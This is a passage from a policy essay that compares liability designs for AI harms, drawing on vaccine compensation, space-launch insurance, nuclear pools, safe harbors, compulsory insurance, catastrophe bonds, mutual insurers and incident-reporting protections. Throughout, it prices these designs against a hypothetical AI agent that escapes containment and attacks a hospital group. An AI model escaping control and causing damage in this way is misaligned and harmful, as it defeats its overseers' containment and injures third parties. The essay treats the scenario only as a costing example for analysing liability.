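A family can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the 1986 law bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would then ensure that manufacturers improved their designs as science advanced. The tax doesn't encourage such improvements, because a manufacturer pays the same 75 cents however safe its vaccine is.

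Vaccine buyers pay the tax that funds this program, which limits the subsidy from other taxpayers. Critics complain more about long delays and the $250,000 limits, which have lost about two-thirds of their value to inflation since 1986. The program is still more generous than the fund that Congress created under the PREP Act for emergency products such as Covid vaccines. The PREP Act fund pays nothing for pain or lawyers, and by mid-2025 it had compensated only a few dozen of roughly 14,000 Covid claims. Under a waiver that comes with a fund, victims could therefore recover most of their losses or almost nothing.

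A fund for AI would need broader rules than the vaccine program, which compensates people for injuries but doesn't cover property. Under the same rules, the hospital group would get nothing for its machines. A table of AI injuries would also be hard to write, because researchers have only a few years of AI incidents to study, compared with decades of research on vaccine reactions.

### Space launches

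A company that launches rockets commercially needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since 1988, federal law has divided the cost of injuries and damage to third parties into layers:

1. The FAA estimates the largest loss that is reasonably likely, using a threshold of one chance in 10 million. The company buys that much insurance, up to $500 million.
2. Above the insurance, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion in the money of the late 1980s, or about $4 billion today. Congress has to vote for the money first, and the promise does not cover a company's willful misconduct.
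3. Above the government's layer, the company is liable again.

The companies involved in a launch also sign cross-waivers, promising not to sue each other. If the rocket explodes with a satellite on board, the satellite's owner bears that loss. People outside the launch, such as a farmer whose barn is burned by falling debris, have not signed a waiver and can still sue.

Launch companies pay no premium for the government's layer, so critics see it as a taxpayer subsidy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, warned in 2012 that the FAA's method of estimating losses was outdated. If an estimate is too low, the company buys too little insurance and the government's share starts at a lower level of losses. Launch companies answer that foreign governments are more generous. France, for example, caps a launch company's liability at about 60 million euros.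 The U.S. government paid nothing under its arrangement in the first thirty years, but that is weak evidence about a layer meant for very rare accidents.

In all three industries, a federal agency reviews the plant, vaccine or launch beforehand, so companies have reasons other than lawsuits to be careful. An AI developer that received the same financial terms without a comparable review would get a much better deal.

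### Safe harbors for certified developers

As introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state attorney general approve private organizations to set safety standards and certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used its certificate as a defense. The plan resembles Dean Ball's proposal for private governance. The bill did not become law in 2025.

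The certification system would have been more demanding than the Illinois waiver bill, under which developers wrote their own safety protocols. But a developer choosing among certifiers has a reason to pick a lenient one. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that nobody in such a system loses money if a certificate is wrong. Banks similarly paid rating agencies to grade mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and many of the top grades proved badly mistaken. An attorney general could withdraw approval from a careless certifier, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

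The details of the standard matter as much as the certifier's honesty. Suppose the standard requires the $10 million containment system from the earlier example. A developer that buys the system avoids all liability, so the safe harbor gives it an even stronger reason to buy than ordinary liability does. If the standard leaves the system out, a certified developer has no financial reason to buy it. In both cases, the hospital group bears the whole $1.2 billion loss if an agent escapes.

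A milder law could treat certification the way Montana treats a power company's wildfire plan. The court would presume that a certified developer had been careful, and the hospital group could try to prove otherwise.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, as nearly every state requires of car owners. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to find out which cars are dangerous. The institute rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, for example. CSIS describes a similar effect in construction. Model building codes have no legal force of their own, but state and local governments almost always adopt them, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and base their prices on the grade.

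Compulsory insurance also helps when a company can't pay the full damages. The developer with only $400 million to lose had no reason to buy the containment system. If the law made it insure for the full $1.2 billion, its premium would reflect the full expected loss, and the system would be worth buying.

This works only if AI developers can buy the insurance, and they already struggle to buy enough. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) identifies openings for specialty insurers and startups, but a requirement far above what they can offer would effectively ban frontier development. A developer could also try to satisfy the law through a captive, an insurer it owns. The developer's corporate group would still bear the loss, so a good law would restrict captives.

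Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three layers to deal with the shortage. Developers would buy compulsory private insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would provide reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against the most extreme losses. The nuclear system instead uses its industry pool for accidents too large for the first layer. Stetler's federal layer would draw the same complaint as the government's promise on space launches unless developers paid a realistic price for it.

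*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes raising money from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up a sum, perhaps $700 million, and earn interest on it. If a defined disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, which goes toward the damage. Investors would demand more interest from a developer they thought careless, which would give the developer a reason to improve. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes, which have measurable wind speeds and a century of records. Investors in an AI bond would instead have to trust someone's estimate of how likely an agent is to escape, and the contract would need a clear definition of an AI disaster.

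### A mutual insurer

A mutual insurer belongs to its customers, who pay one another's losses. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 in Philadelphia, a city of tightly packed wooden houses. The mutual encouraged brick construction and spread fire-prevention practices.

In September 2026, the same three writers proposed a mutual for frontier developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026). They argue that ordinary lawsuits are too slow and usually end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. The writers have a commercial interest in the subject, since Dattani and Kvist founded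 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that works on insurance for AI, and Trout is a research fellow there.

The nuclear industry is a better precedent than eighteenth-century fire insurance. After Three Mile Island, plant owners set up an institute whose teams, partly drawn from other plants, inspect and grade each site. The mutual insurer that covers the plants' own property takes those grades into account. Owners accept this scrutiny partly because they could lose money and public support if another company had an accident.

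Developers may not volunteer for such an arrangement, but a proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) could push them into it. Frontier companies would share the liability that remains when one of them can't pay. Because they might have to pay for a rival's disaster, they would have a reason to watch each other and might set up a mutual insurer to protect themselves, as many large American law firms have done.

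If five developers shared the hospital group's loss equally, each would pay $240 million. The containment system would save the developer that needs it $3.6 million a year, much less than its $10 million cost. But it would save the other four a total of $14.4 million a year, so they would have good reason to require the system for membership or charge a member without it more.

A mutual of five companies is also fragile. It could manage the hospital attack, but a $300 billion disaster would cost each member $60 billion, and one careless company could ruin several careful ones. If the same flaw affected several members' models, they would all have claims at once. Members would also judge their rivals' products and could use strict membership rules to keep a newcomer out, so competition authorities would need to monitor the mutual.

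### Dividing the bill by contract

Businesses can divide liability among themselves without reducing what an injured third party can recover. Suppose a developer hires a contractor to build the environment where it tests its agents, and their contract requires the contractor to pay 25% of any damage an escaped agent causes. The hospital group can still sue the developer for the full $1.2 billion. The developer can then claim $300 million from the contractor. If the contractor has gone bankrupt, the developer bears that share as well.

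This arrangement is close to the cross-waivers for space launches, but without the government's layer of coverage. It lets the companies that understand the risk negotiate over it, and it needs no new waiver.

### Who would pay for the hospital attack

The table applies each design to the runaway agent example. As before, the $10 million system cuts the yearly chance of the attack from 2% to 0.5%. There are five equal developers, and insurers charge exactly the expected loss. The nuclear and launch rows assume $500 million of insurance, and the fund covers property.

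| Design | Who bears the $1.2 billion | What the safeguard saves the developer each year | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear model | The developer's insurer pays $500 million, and the five developers pay $140 million each | $9.6 million | No, by a small margin |
| Vaccine model, with a flat levy | The fund, and so all developers and their customers | Nothing | No |
| Launch model | The insurer pays $500 million, and taxpayers pay $700 million if Congress agrees | $7.5 million | No |
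| Safe harbor that requires the safeguard | The hospital group, if the developer complied | $24 million | Yes |
| Safe harbor that does not require it | The hospital group | Nothing | No |
| Compulsory insurance for the full loss | The insurer | $18 million | Yes |
| Mutual with equal contributions | The five developers, at $240 million each | $3.6 million | Only if the other members insist |
| Contract with a solvent contractor | The developer pays $900 million and the contractor $300 million | $13.5 million | Yes |

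The hospital group gets paid under every design except the safe harbors, though under the launch model more than half of its money depends on a vote in Congress. The designs that pay victims most reliably don't always make the developer careful, because spreading a loss over many companies or taxpayers leaves less of it with the company that could have prevented it.

Charging careless developers more can restore some of that incentive. The vaccine-style levy would work like an insurance premium if it rose for developers with poor containment. Compulsory insurance would lose its $18 million saving if insurers couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones, because they would charge both the same. A regulator could also require the containment system, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires safety equipment in reactors.

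### Protection for reporting incidents

Lawmakers can also protect companies that report their failures, without changing who pays for the damage. American law currently requires little reporting of AI incidents. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September 2026, a company that sees alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

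Aviation has encouraged voluntary reports for half a century. The FAA wanted to hear about near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends to the wrong altitude. She sends NASA a report, and NASA removes her name before sharing the lessons. The FAA may still learn of the mistake from radar and record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets these conditions:

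- Her mistake was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she filed the report within ten days.

The system limits only official penalties. If the descent throws a passenger against the ceiling and breaks his neck, he can still sue the airline as usual. The pilot would probably also lose her protection from those penalties, because an injury that serious counts as an accident.

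In November 2026, several news reports described a similar idea for AI but differed on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg story, reports that officials on President Trump's AI task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that suffer such attacks, which would include the hospital group. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report on the November 12 meeting, mentions only options to let critical infrastructure providers report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

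The White House does not seem to have published the recommendation. Reuters relied on a spokesperson's statement, and Bloomberg on an unnamed official who described a closed meeting. The software company Emergent went further in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, calling the plan a "liability safe harbor", which a reader could easily mistake for protection from lawsuits.

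These accounts describe a request that federal agencies hold back from regulatory action, and none mentions private lawsuits. An agency that declines to fine a developer does not cancel anybody's negligence claim, so the hospital group could still sue for $1.2 billion. But it might lose some indirect help, because an agency that doesn't investigate produces no findings for claimants to use. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, had said in October of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). At that point, the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

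A bill from Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, would also separate investigation from blame. The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced on November 18, would create a board to find the causes of major cyber incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would have no enforcement powers and that its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. Courts could still assign liability. Congress would need to decide whether claimants could use the board's conclusions, as federal law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about plane crashes out of lawsuits for damages.

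Protecting developers from regulators would remove only part of their reason to keep quiet about incidents, because claimants' lawyers could still use their reports. Congress addressed this problem for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Claimants generally can't obtain the analysis of an error that a hospital prepares for an approved safety organization, but they can still obtain the patient's medical records. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's incident report out of court while still letting the hospital group obtain the agent's logs.
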